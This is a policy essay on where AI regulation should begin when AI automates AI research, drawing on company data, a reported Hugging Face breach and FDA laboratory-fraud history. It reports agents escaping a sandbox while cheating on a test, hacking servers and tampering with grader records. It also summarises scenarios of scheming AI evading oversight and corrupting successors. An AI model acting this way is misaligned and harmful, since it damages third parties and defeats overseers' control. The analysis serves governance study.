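# Where the regulatory perimeter should sit when AI automates AI research

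## How AI is used to build AI, and where regulation usually begins

A regulatory perimeter is the line between the activities and organisations a regulator may oversee and those it may not. In food hygiene, for example, selling meals puts a cook inside the perimeter. Someone who cooks for friends at home can run the kitchen more or less as they please, but if they start selling the same meals, an inspector may come in, check the fridge and, in a bad case, close the business.

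Under much of the law on technology, a company's duties begin when its product reaches the market. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits this pattern less well than it did a few years ago, because the companies that build the most capable models now use those models, often before anyone outside has access to them, to build the next ones. This practice is called AI research automation, and the work it covers includes writing code, running experiments, and proposing and testing ideas. The dispute is over whether regulators should oversee that work or wait for the resulting product.

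### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Training begins with pretraining, in which a company runs a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Engineers track progress using the "loss", a measure of prediction error. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as measuring how well the raw model compresses the information in text. A model that has only been pretrained can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant.

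The company then trains the model further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. The pretraining loss doesn't reflect this later training, so two models with the same loss can end up with quite different abilities.

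In principle, testing comes after training, but in practice the two overlap. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, look for dangerous abilities and signs of unintended behaviour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, where a check just before release might once have seemed enough.

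Before releasing a model, a company usually deploys it internally, making it available only within its own organisation. Anthropic, for instance, records the date its staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release date. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of how to govern internal deployment, points out that a model inside the company may run under weaker safety constraints than the public version. It may also have permission to change code and execute commands on the company's own systems, and staff may give it research tasks that no customer would.

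Product law normally starts to apply at release, when the model becomes available to anyone outside the company, but some rules apply earlier. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the rules on how laboratories plan, run, record, report and archive nonclinical safety studies, applies long before a medicine goes on sale. Apollo Research found that aviation and the nuclear industry also have controls on handling and use before sale. Its study also raises the possibility that a company might keep its best model in-house for the whole of the model's working life, in which case rules that start at release would never apply to it.

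### Research tasks that AI does, and those that people keep

Most of the automation runs through agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. To see what its researchers use them for, OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into six phases of AI development defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

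*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, gives a similar but more detailed account. It reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Claude is also strong at experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world gain, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the informative part is the comparison between models.

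Open-ended research is harder to score. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

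People keep most of their advantage over AI in judging what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because the researcher had gone off on an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models have therefore become useful for rescuing sessions that have gone off course, but this still falls short of having better research taste than the people they work with.

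### What the company figures count

The most recent figures are the companies' own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The hours indicate a task's difficulty, and an agent may need much more or less time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the success rates behind this average ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to about 25% on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

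The 46% is a share of what researchers chose to delegate, and those choices change over time. The figure understates the gain if staff hand over harder problems as the agents improve, and it rises without any change in ability if staff learn which jobs to keep for themselves. For its earlier success rates, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

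In August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose many authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, cites the figure. To produce it, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from a month of work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into a few hundred categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude graded the result on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. The scale resembles the one for self-driving cars and runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work reached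 the top level, but more than 90% was at the level of collaboration between people and AI or higher.

One weakness of this method is that Anthropic's own model both gathers and grades the evidence. Another is that the sample leaves out unrecorded conversations and decisions, which include some of the most important choices in research. Leading a quarter of the work also does not mean that AI produces a quarter of the progress, because the tasks it leads may never have been bottlenecks.

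Both companies also publish cruder numbers. OpenAI reports two measures of effort. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. OpenAI put the second figure at $2,400 in its November report. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

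For a regulator, gaps in the evidence are a more serious problem than its imprecision. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that the existing data, mostly scores on standard tests, may not reflect automation in real workplaces. The data also do not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, or whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace with it. Almost all the public evidence comes from companies that chose to publish it. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these releases as patchy and voluntary.

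### The feedback loop

Internal deployment turns the stages of a model's life, from pretraining to release, into a loop. A company uses a new model for research, the research yields a more capable model, and the company then uses that model for further research. The effect could be large, according to GovAI, because only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, whereas a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, which might add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

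Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI improving the next generation of AI. Anthropic reserves the term for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, while OpenAI writes of "progress toward RSI" and calls the end point "full RSI". It is easier to think of RSI as a spectrum. At one end, an engineer accepts a few lines of suggested code. Further along, agents run whole experiments toward a goal that a person has set. In full RSI, AI develops each new generation without human intervention. Today's companies are somewhere in the middle, and no single event marks the move from one degree to the next, which makes RSI hard to define in law.

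Some outside evidence now suggests that using AI to build AI has begun to affect the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed more than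 half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

A doubling of overall progress implies a far larger speedup for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up:

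growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply all of the extra growth. Suppose it used to account for half of the total. It must then improve three times as fast for the total to double; if it used to account for two thirds, two and a half times as fast. Finding better algorithms, in turn, takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

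rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute held fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so even more labour is needed. Cotra settles on a speedup of roughly ten times for researchers, but calls the number very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses nearly the same equation to dispute METR's 80% figure. When a company's researchers become faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that hardware then accounts for part of the acceleration. By this estimate, AI's own share is less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity. Outsiders cannot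 settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80%. The disagreement matters in practice because if the loop runs largely through chips that a company has to buy, it is slower and easier to observe than one that runs through software alone.

Computing power is one of several limits on how much AI can speed up AI research. Chip production or electricity supply may fall behind demand, and good research judgement may not improve with scale. Organisations also run into Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI made nine tenths of a project instantaneous, the project could go at most ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. Anthropic has already met this problem, with human review of code as the new bottleneck. But most progress in AI comes from patient trial and error, which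 agents do well, and each improvement in the models may ease the next bottleneck. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the coming year. CSET is more cautious and holds that the extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

Regulation that begins at release does not cover this loop. A regulator's oversight of a model would start only when its developer offered it to the public, by which time the model might have spent months helping to build its successor. Legislators could instead start regulation at internal deployment, at the training run, or at the experiments that come before training. Each earlier starting point would cover more of the loop, but also more ordinary, harmless research.

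## Which harms can occur before release, and the case for regulating only products

Regulating AI before release is justified only if serious harm can happen that early. Those who want regulators to look inside AI companies believe it can. An internal model might harm people outside the company or pass its flaws on to the models it helps build. Capability might grow faster than the tests and safeguards meant to contain it, and a few people might gain great power from a system nobody else knows about. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, concludes that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Opponents reply that harm comes from how people use a technology, and that existing law already deals with it. They also argue that rules on research are hard to define, easily discourage useful work, and are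 written by officials who know less than the developers.

The case for regulating what AI companies do before release rested mostly on scenarios, notably those Apollo Research published in 2025, until a real example occurred in the summer of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruder was a group of its own AI agents. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards included in customers' versions. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

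The agents got out of the sandbox while looking for ways to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with full safeguards, played the smaller part. The model with the "broadest confirmed role" was an internal-only research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it, so rules that begin at release would never have applied to it.

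For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let three outside investigators spend a total of six days at the company examining what the agents had done. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found them. The test made matters worse because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

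OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline and fixed the faults they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. A day later agents were on the internet again. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the worst of it. This account comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier events in training or the company's response.

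People disagree about how much to read into the incident. OpenAI's customers lost no data, nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson is how self-serving hype pushes regulators toward the wrong fixes. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has also collected 44 cases in which the big companies' agents escaped from a test, faked a result or did something their users had not wanted. A faked result is much less serious than a break-in, so the count is better evidence of how common misbehaviour is than of how bad it gets.

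### Whether a rule on internal use would have changed the outcome

A rule that began at internal deployment might have made no difference. Such rules usually require a company to test a model before using it, and this incident happened during that kind of test. The agents sent their first unauthorised messages even earlier, in training runs in May. A rule would have had to cover both training and testing to catch the problem.

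A law could require companies to use their customer safeguards internally too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's usual ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But OpenAI's customer safeguards also include filters that block dangerous hacking tasks, and those would have blocked the test. A law that required every safeguard at all times would prevent companies and governments from finding out what the models can do.

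Monitoring doesn't have this drawback. OpenAI already used automated monitors to check its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. By its own estimate, the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight. An alert also achieves little unless someone acts on it, as the one in June showed.

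OpenAI has since adopted rules that address both weaknesses. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a law had imposed these two requirements in May, it would probably have prevented the break-in or cut it short. But OpenAI wrote the rules with hindsight. Before July, it had not seen the need for them in its own tests, and a legislature probably would not have either.

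American law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that, under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it's unclear whether that happened here. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway and reported it to the European Union's AI Office.

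The company then went further than the law required. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model and its derivatives. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Goryachev reports that OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, and stronger security throughout development. OpenAI had opposed the state's law before it passed. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the incident had it become law.

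Members of Congress responded with several proposals. One bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A third would add model containment requirements to a bill already before the House (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

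Even a good rule for developers would leave a gap, because other organisations test these models too. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes an incident during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that would fall outside a perimeter covering only AI companies. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created several false identities to get a real maintainer to approve it.

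### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

A flaw in an internal model may also cause harm later, through the models that come after it. In one of Apollo Research's scenarios, a company gives an advanced system the broad task of improving AI research. The system does well at first, cutting the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it harder work, more computing power and more freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Quietly working around these obstacles gets results, which training rewards. Over many rounds the system develops a stable tendency to gather resources, avoid oversight and protect its goal, and it hides this because the developers would otherwise step in.

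Apollo Research defines scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. A scheming system that runs a company's AI research could sabotage safety work, set up hidden projects and influence the training of its successors. By the time anyone noticed, millions of copies might be at work across the company and its partners, and the developers might be unable to regain control.

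*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a flaw could reach the next model. Agents may produce much of that model's training data and could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in it. They could also falsify the results of safety experiments. Companies also use AI models to judge other models' behaviour, and a judge with bad goals could fail to report what it finds.

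Nobody has observed this whole chain of events, but the Hugging Face investigation found parts of it. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings, and that this became more common during one of the runs that produced the internal model. Some agents tried to erase or alter the records of their cheating to fool the automatic graders, though there was little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left from the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. In that case, the problem passed between models through shared computers, without one training the other.

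The agents were pursuing test scores, however, and there is no evidence that they sought lasting power. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, still found the incident alarming, and wrote that compared with the cheating of six months before, it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins inside the company. This is a personal judgement, and others who have read the same evidence may think the incident was much further from a takeover.

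A defender of product regulation could point out that regulators can catch inherited flaws that show up in tests by testing a new model before it goes on sale. This works less well if the model behaves better when tested, or if the older, flawed model helped write the test or grade the answers, and it doesn't catch flaws in a model that never goes on sale.

### Capability that grows faster than the safeguards

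Apollo Research also considers what happens if AI simply makes research much faster. Its example starts from an estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so that after one year a company needs only a third of the computing power to train a system of the same ability. It then supposes that AI raises the improvement to ninefold. If E₀ is the efficiency of the algorithms at the start, their efficiency after t years is:

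without AI: E(t) = E₀ × 3ᵗ

with AI: E(t) = E₀ × 9ᵗ

Efficiency normally triples in a year. In the example, AI raises the yearly gain to 9-fold, and because 9 is 3 squared, the company makes a normal year's progress in six months. Apollo Research describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but research is going only twice as fast. At three times the speed, efficiency would grow 27-fold in a year and triple in four months. The example is therefore less extreme than it sounds. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, is already close to a doubling, although it measures how quickly the models improve overall and not just their algorithms.

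Speed is a problem mainly because checking takes time. A company has every reason to use a better research system as soon as it has one, which leaves little time to examine it. Clymer and colleagues call the result "adaptation lag" and think it affects governments as well as companies. When they wrote, in April 2025, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to track what companies were using internally. Theft makes the lag more dangerous, because whoever stole a sufficiently capable model could use it to build better ones without a large team of researchers.

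Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found that Astra, then unreleased, had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability, and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. This can be used to argue for or against regulating only products. No law required the pause, but it came just after a serious breach, and a company that was behind in the race might have carried on.

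A regulator that acts only at release could still hold a model back for as long as testing takes. The delay would protect customers, but it would not protect anyone if the model were stolen or escaped in the meantime.

### Power that a few people gain unseen

In Apollo Research's last scenario, the AI may do exactly as it is told. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's newest system. They may start with ordinary business aims and drift toward personal ones. Corporate wrongdoing normally needs many people, any of whom might refuse or talk, and it leaves a paper trail. With a capable enough AI system, the group needs hardly anyone else. It could use the system to produce persuasive material, plan complicated schemes, and eventually move against an elected government, for instance by hacking automated military systems or secretly developing weapons.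 Outsiders might see no warning signs, because progress that comes from better software doesn't require new data centres.

This argument has the weakest evidence of the four, since nothing like the scenario it describes has happened. The company might also be unable to keep its work secret. If faster research depends heavily on computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, the company would have to buy a great many chips, and people would notice. Some versions of the scenario also require the armed forces to have adopted the company's systems. Supplying a model to the military is a release, and the government could set conditions as the customer.

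Still, the early steps all take place inside the company. Product regulation does not address what matters there: who can use the best model, for what purpose, and whether anyone keeps a record.

### "Regulate use, not development"

The best-known case against regulating AI development comes from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that governments have usually regulated how people use a technology rather than how they develop it. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but it doesn't create special rules for making hammers. Lawmakers likewise put no burdens on the internet's basic protocols but still held people responsible for breaking the law online. Perault adds that rules on how engineers build a model do little for fraud victims, since fraud is illegal whether or not the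 criminal uses AI.

This argument is persuasive for crimes like fraud, where the perpetrator chooses the victim and the purpose, so it makes sense to hold that person responsible. The hammer is a poor comparison for the Hugging Face case because nobody told the agents to attack anyone. The history is also more mixed than Perault suggests. Apollo Research's review of other industries found that regulators control some work with dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides before anything reaches the market.

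A deeper difficulty with "regulate use" is that automating AI research is itself a use of AI, so building a model and using one are no longer separate activities. A company that has a model write code and run experiments is using it, just as a customer would be. Taken literally, the slogan would therefore allow rules on internal deployment, though it would still rule out most rules on how a company trains a model.

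The a16z plan for federal legislation lists punishing misuse first, but it also includes protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national standard for transparency about models. The firm and its critics may be closer on disclosure than on any requirement that companies get permission.

### Whether liability is enough

Perault's claim that existing law has no exceptions for AI is worth taking seriously, because liability does not depend on release. A company whose agents damage someone else's computers may have to pay even if it never meant to sell the model. Liability also lets the company decide how to prevent harm, which is useful when the best precautions change every few months. If the threat of lawsuits made companies careful enough, there would be less need for inspectors.

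But the victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face had found clues that pointed to OpenAI, and the two companies worked out the connection when OpenAI got in touch. A smaller victim of a less cooperative developer might never have found out. It can also be unclear who is at fault when no person ordered the attack. In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). There would be less reason for the bill if existing law plainly covered such cases.

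The size of the penalty is another problem. Courts generally award compensation for the damage done, and the financial damage at Hugging Face was limited, so a lawsuit would bring only a small penalty for a failure that might have been far worse. In a catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and the threat of an even larger award would add no deterrence. If a few people are secretly gaining power, there may be no one to bring a case until it is too late. Liability works best for harm that is moderate and easy to trace, but much of the worry about internal models concerns other kinds.

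### Whether rules would discourage research

Perault and two colleagues defend the same position in a later a16z piece, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. They argue that rules on development are hard to define, easy to get around and soon out of date, and they note that people can't agree on what counts as AI. They also say that uncertainty about the rules already discourages open-source releases and gives large companies an advantage. Perault's earlier essay similarly argues that a big company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a start-up cannot. a16z invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in making this argument, but fixed costs do fall hardest on small firms.

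The worry about definitions is also justified. OpenAI's internal model went from training to testing within weeks, and its agents misbehaved during both stages. A rule written for only one stage would not have covered the misbehavior in the other.

Badly designed rules could even discourage safety research. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a company that must report what its risk assessments find but doesn't have to carry out any particular assessment, which gives it a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. They suggest setting minimum requirements for the assessments and asking for reports at regular intervals, so that companies don't rush the work before a launch. The cost to start-ups is simpler to address, by applying the rules only to the few companies that build frontier models. The choice of trigger is then important, but the cost to start-ups isn't a reason to exempt every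 company.

### What regulators don't know

The remaining objection is that officials understand AI less well than the companies do. The Cato Institute compares claiming to know in 2026 where AI is headed to claiming the same about the internet in 1996. This is a strong argument against detailed technical requirements. A regulator that had specified in 2025 exactly how companies should build a sandbox might well have approved the one that failed.

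The case for regulating only products is much weaker as an argument against a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena treat the gap in knowledge as the reason to require reports, and they criticise the state laws for not making companies report unless there is deception or a higher risk of catastrophe. Often nobody can tell whether either is present without an investigation.

The objection also assumes that the company knows what is happening inside it. At OpenAI, one team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. A regulator would have known less than either group. But if OpenAI had been required to send the regulator a report in May, someone at the company would have had to find out what the agents were doing and write it down.

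## How laboratory fraud brought safety testing under inspection

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem in the 1970s. It relied on companies' reports of their own tests to judge whether drugs were safe, and it rarely saw the laboratories that did the testing. Some of those laboratories turned out to have produced careless or invented results. The agency then began to inspect laboratories regularly and wrote the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules for them to follow.

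### A system that relied on companies' reports

A drug company needed the FDA's approval before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it. The first application relied mainly on laboratory and animal studies, which the company (the "sponsor") either ran itself or bought from a contract laboratory. Lemke (1979) points out in *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry*, a review for a Senate committee, that people copied, summarised and passed on the results several times before the FDA saw them. Anyone who handled the results could change or omit something.

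The FDA had plenty of warning. It had approved a cholesterol drug called MER 29 on the manufacturer's data, and people involved in the animal studies later revealed that figures in the application did not match the original records and that some were false. Paul Lowinger, a doctor who tested drugs for companies, told senators in 1968 that he had helped to prepare 27 reports showing toxic effects and that the companies had sent the FDA the data from only nine. The FDA replied that some of these reports had not been required. James Goddard, a former head of the agency, had already complained publicly of "clear attempts to slip something by us".

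In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to report to the FDA regularly. But the agency still left sponsors to supervise the tests. Its staff could compare one investigator's results with another's and audit a study that looked odd, but these checks helped little when there was only one study or when the false figures looked normal. Animal tests got the least attention. A government review panel found in 1977 that hardly anyone oversaw them, even inside the drug companies, partly because results seldom reached the medical journals until human trials began.

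### Searle and Biometric Testing

The FDA learned how bad some of the work was when its inspectors began comparing reports with the original records. At G.D. Searle, a large drug company, the FDA scientist Adrian Gross and a colleague examined the studies behind several products. The raw data for Flagyl, which treats a common infection, included notes on animals that had died before the reported feedings. For Aldactone, a drug for high blood pressure and fluid retention, Gross concluded that staff had looked harder for tumours in the untreated animals than in the treated ones. Someone had also left malignant breast tumours in the treated animals out of the computer records. Both errors made the drug look safer than the evidence suggested.

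An FDA task force decided it had no basis for relying on Searle's data. Searle replied that the task force had built sweeping claims on isolated and mostly insignificant mistakes, and that it had corrected the computer error in other documents. The FDA recommended a grand jury inquiry, but prosecutors failed to get an indictment in 1980, according to Schneider's 1983 magazine investigation, *Faking It*. So nobody proved fraud at Searle, but the FDA and Searle could argue over the mistakes only because inspectors had seen the original records.

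Biometric Testing, a private laboratory, was a clearer case. It reported some tests that it never carried out. Twice, for different drugs and sponsors, it also supplied pathology reports on 70 animals that had nothing to do with the study. The laboratory misled its customers as well as the FDA. In May 1979 a grand jury in New Jersey indicted the company and its officials, the first such charges against a private laboratory.

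Alexander Schmidt, who then ran the FDA, told senators in 1975 that he didn't know how common unreliable data was. A year later he said it was more widespread than he would have guessed, and described the area as one "we have simply never been active in regulating". He thought sloppy science was more common than fraud.

### Industrial Bio-Test

The worst case was at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, then the largest private testing laboratory in the country. Rosner and Markowitz write in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (2023) that IBT did about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35–40% of all the tests done in American private laboratories. Schneider gives the 35–40% figure only as an estimate. Rosner and Markowitz are historians who have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, IBT's biggest customer, and much of their evidence comes from company documents disclosed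 in lawsuits.

Conditions at IBT would have ruined many of the studies even if everyone had been honest. In a room staff called the Swamp, a faulty watering system sprayed the cages and left about four inches of water on the floor. Mice drowned and rats died of exposure, and in one two-year study of more than 200 animals the death rate reached 80%. Escaped rodents bred with wild ones and chewed the toes of the caged animals. Staff hunted the escaped rodents with chloroform, and a technician told a grand jury that the fumes from one hunt had killed about 50 study mice and that the study had continued.

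Staff then made up the missing data. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, worked on IBT's tests of PCBs, industrial chemicals that Monsanto sold for use in electrical equipment and paint. He later testified that nobody had collected the rats' body weights for some periods, and that his superior, Paul Wright, invented them. Staff also replaced dead animals with live ones without saying so in the reports.

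Smith's account of two pesticide studies shows how one false record led to others. The manufacturer planned for mice to be fed the chemicals for 18 months. IBT killed the mice after 14 and did not tell the manufacturer for five years. Wright gave Smith a table showing that almost none had died early, though Smith knew from the technician who looked after them that a great many had. A Canadian regulator later became suspicious and asked for the complete raw data on deaths. Smith testified that he spent most of his time over the next four or five months creating records to fit the table. The request led IBT to forge more records, which is a good reason for regulators to visit laboratories as well as requesting data.

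According to Rosner and Markowitz, Monsanto was more than a victim. In 1975 a draft IBT report described one of its PCBs as "slightly tumorigenic" (tending to cause tumours). A Monsanto manager asked IBT to write instead that the chemical did not appear to cause cancer, and IBT did so. Wright had left Monsanto for IBT and returned to Monsanto in 1972 as its toxicology manager. In 1977 IBT's president told Monsanto executives that he guessed the problems in their long-term rodent studies amounted to fraud. Monsanto promoted Wright that year, and it said publicly that he was innocent. It also went on citing the PCB studies as evidence of safety.

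This episode is a warning about making sponsors responsible for checking their contractors as a cheap alternative to inspection. A sponsor may be happy with a bad study if it gives the answer the sponsor wants.

### The Senate hearing and the convictions

The FDA's investigation of IBT began with naproxen, an arthritis drug made by Syntex that the agency had approved in March 1976. The U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977), the record of a hearing held a year later, describes what inspectors found in IBT's 22-month rat study. Original records were missing, it was unclear which animal was which, and IBT had not told Syntex about all the tumours. The study appeared to be the drug's only long-term cancer study. The FDA's drug bureau considered the study unacceptable, but naproxen was still on sale. Syntex distributed more than 140,000 bottles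 of 100 tablets between December 1976 and February 1977.

Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the hearing, said the central problem was that the FDA could not quickly remove an approved drug, even when new information would have prevented its approval. For a time, many thousands of people were taking naproxen without the evidence of safety that the law was supposed to guarantee. A bad study does not prove that a drug is unsafe, and naproxen is still a common painkiller.

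In 1981 a grand jury indicted IBT's former president, Joseph Calandra, and three colleagues. Calandra needed heart surgery, so the judge granted him a mistrial. In 1983 the jury convicted the other three, including Wright, after a trial of about six months.

By then regulators had spent years working out which of IBT's studies they could still use. FDA auditors rejected 618 of the 867 they examined. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, had IBT tests on file for 212 products, and reported in 1983 that only 16% of the tests were valid. Manufacturers had replaced only a few of the invalid ones, and farmers were still using most of the products.

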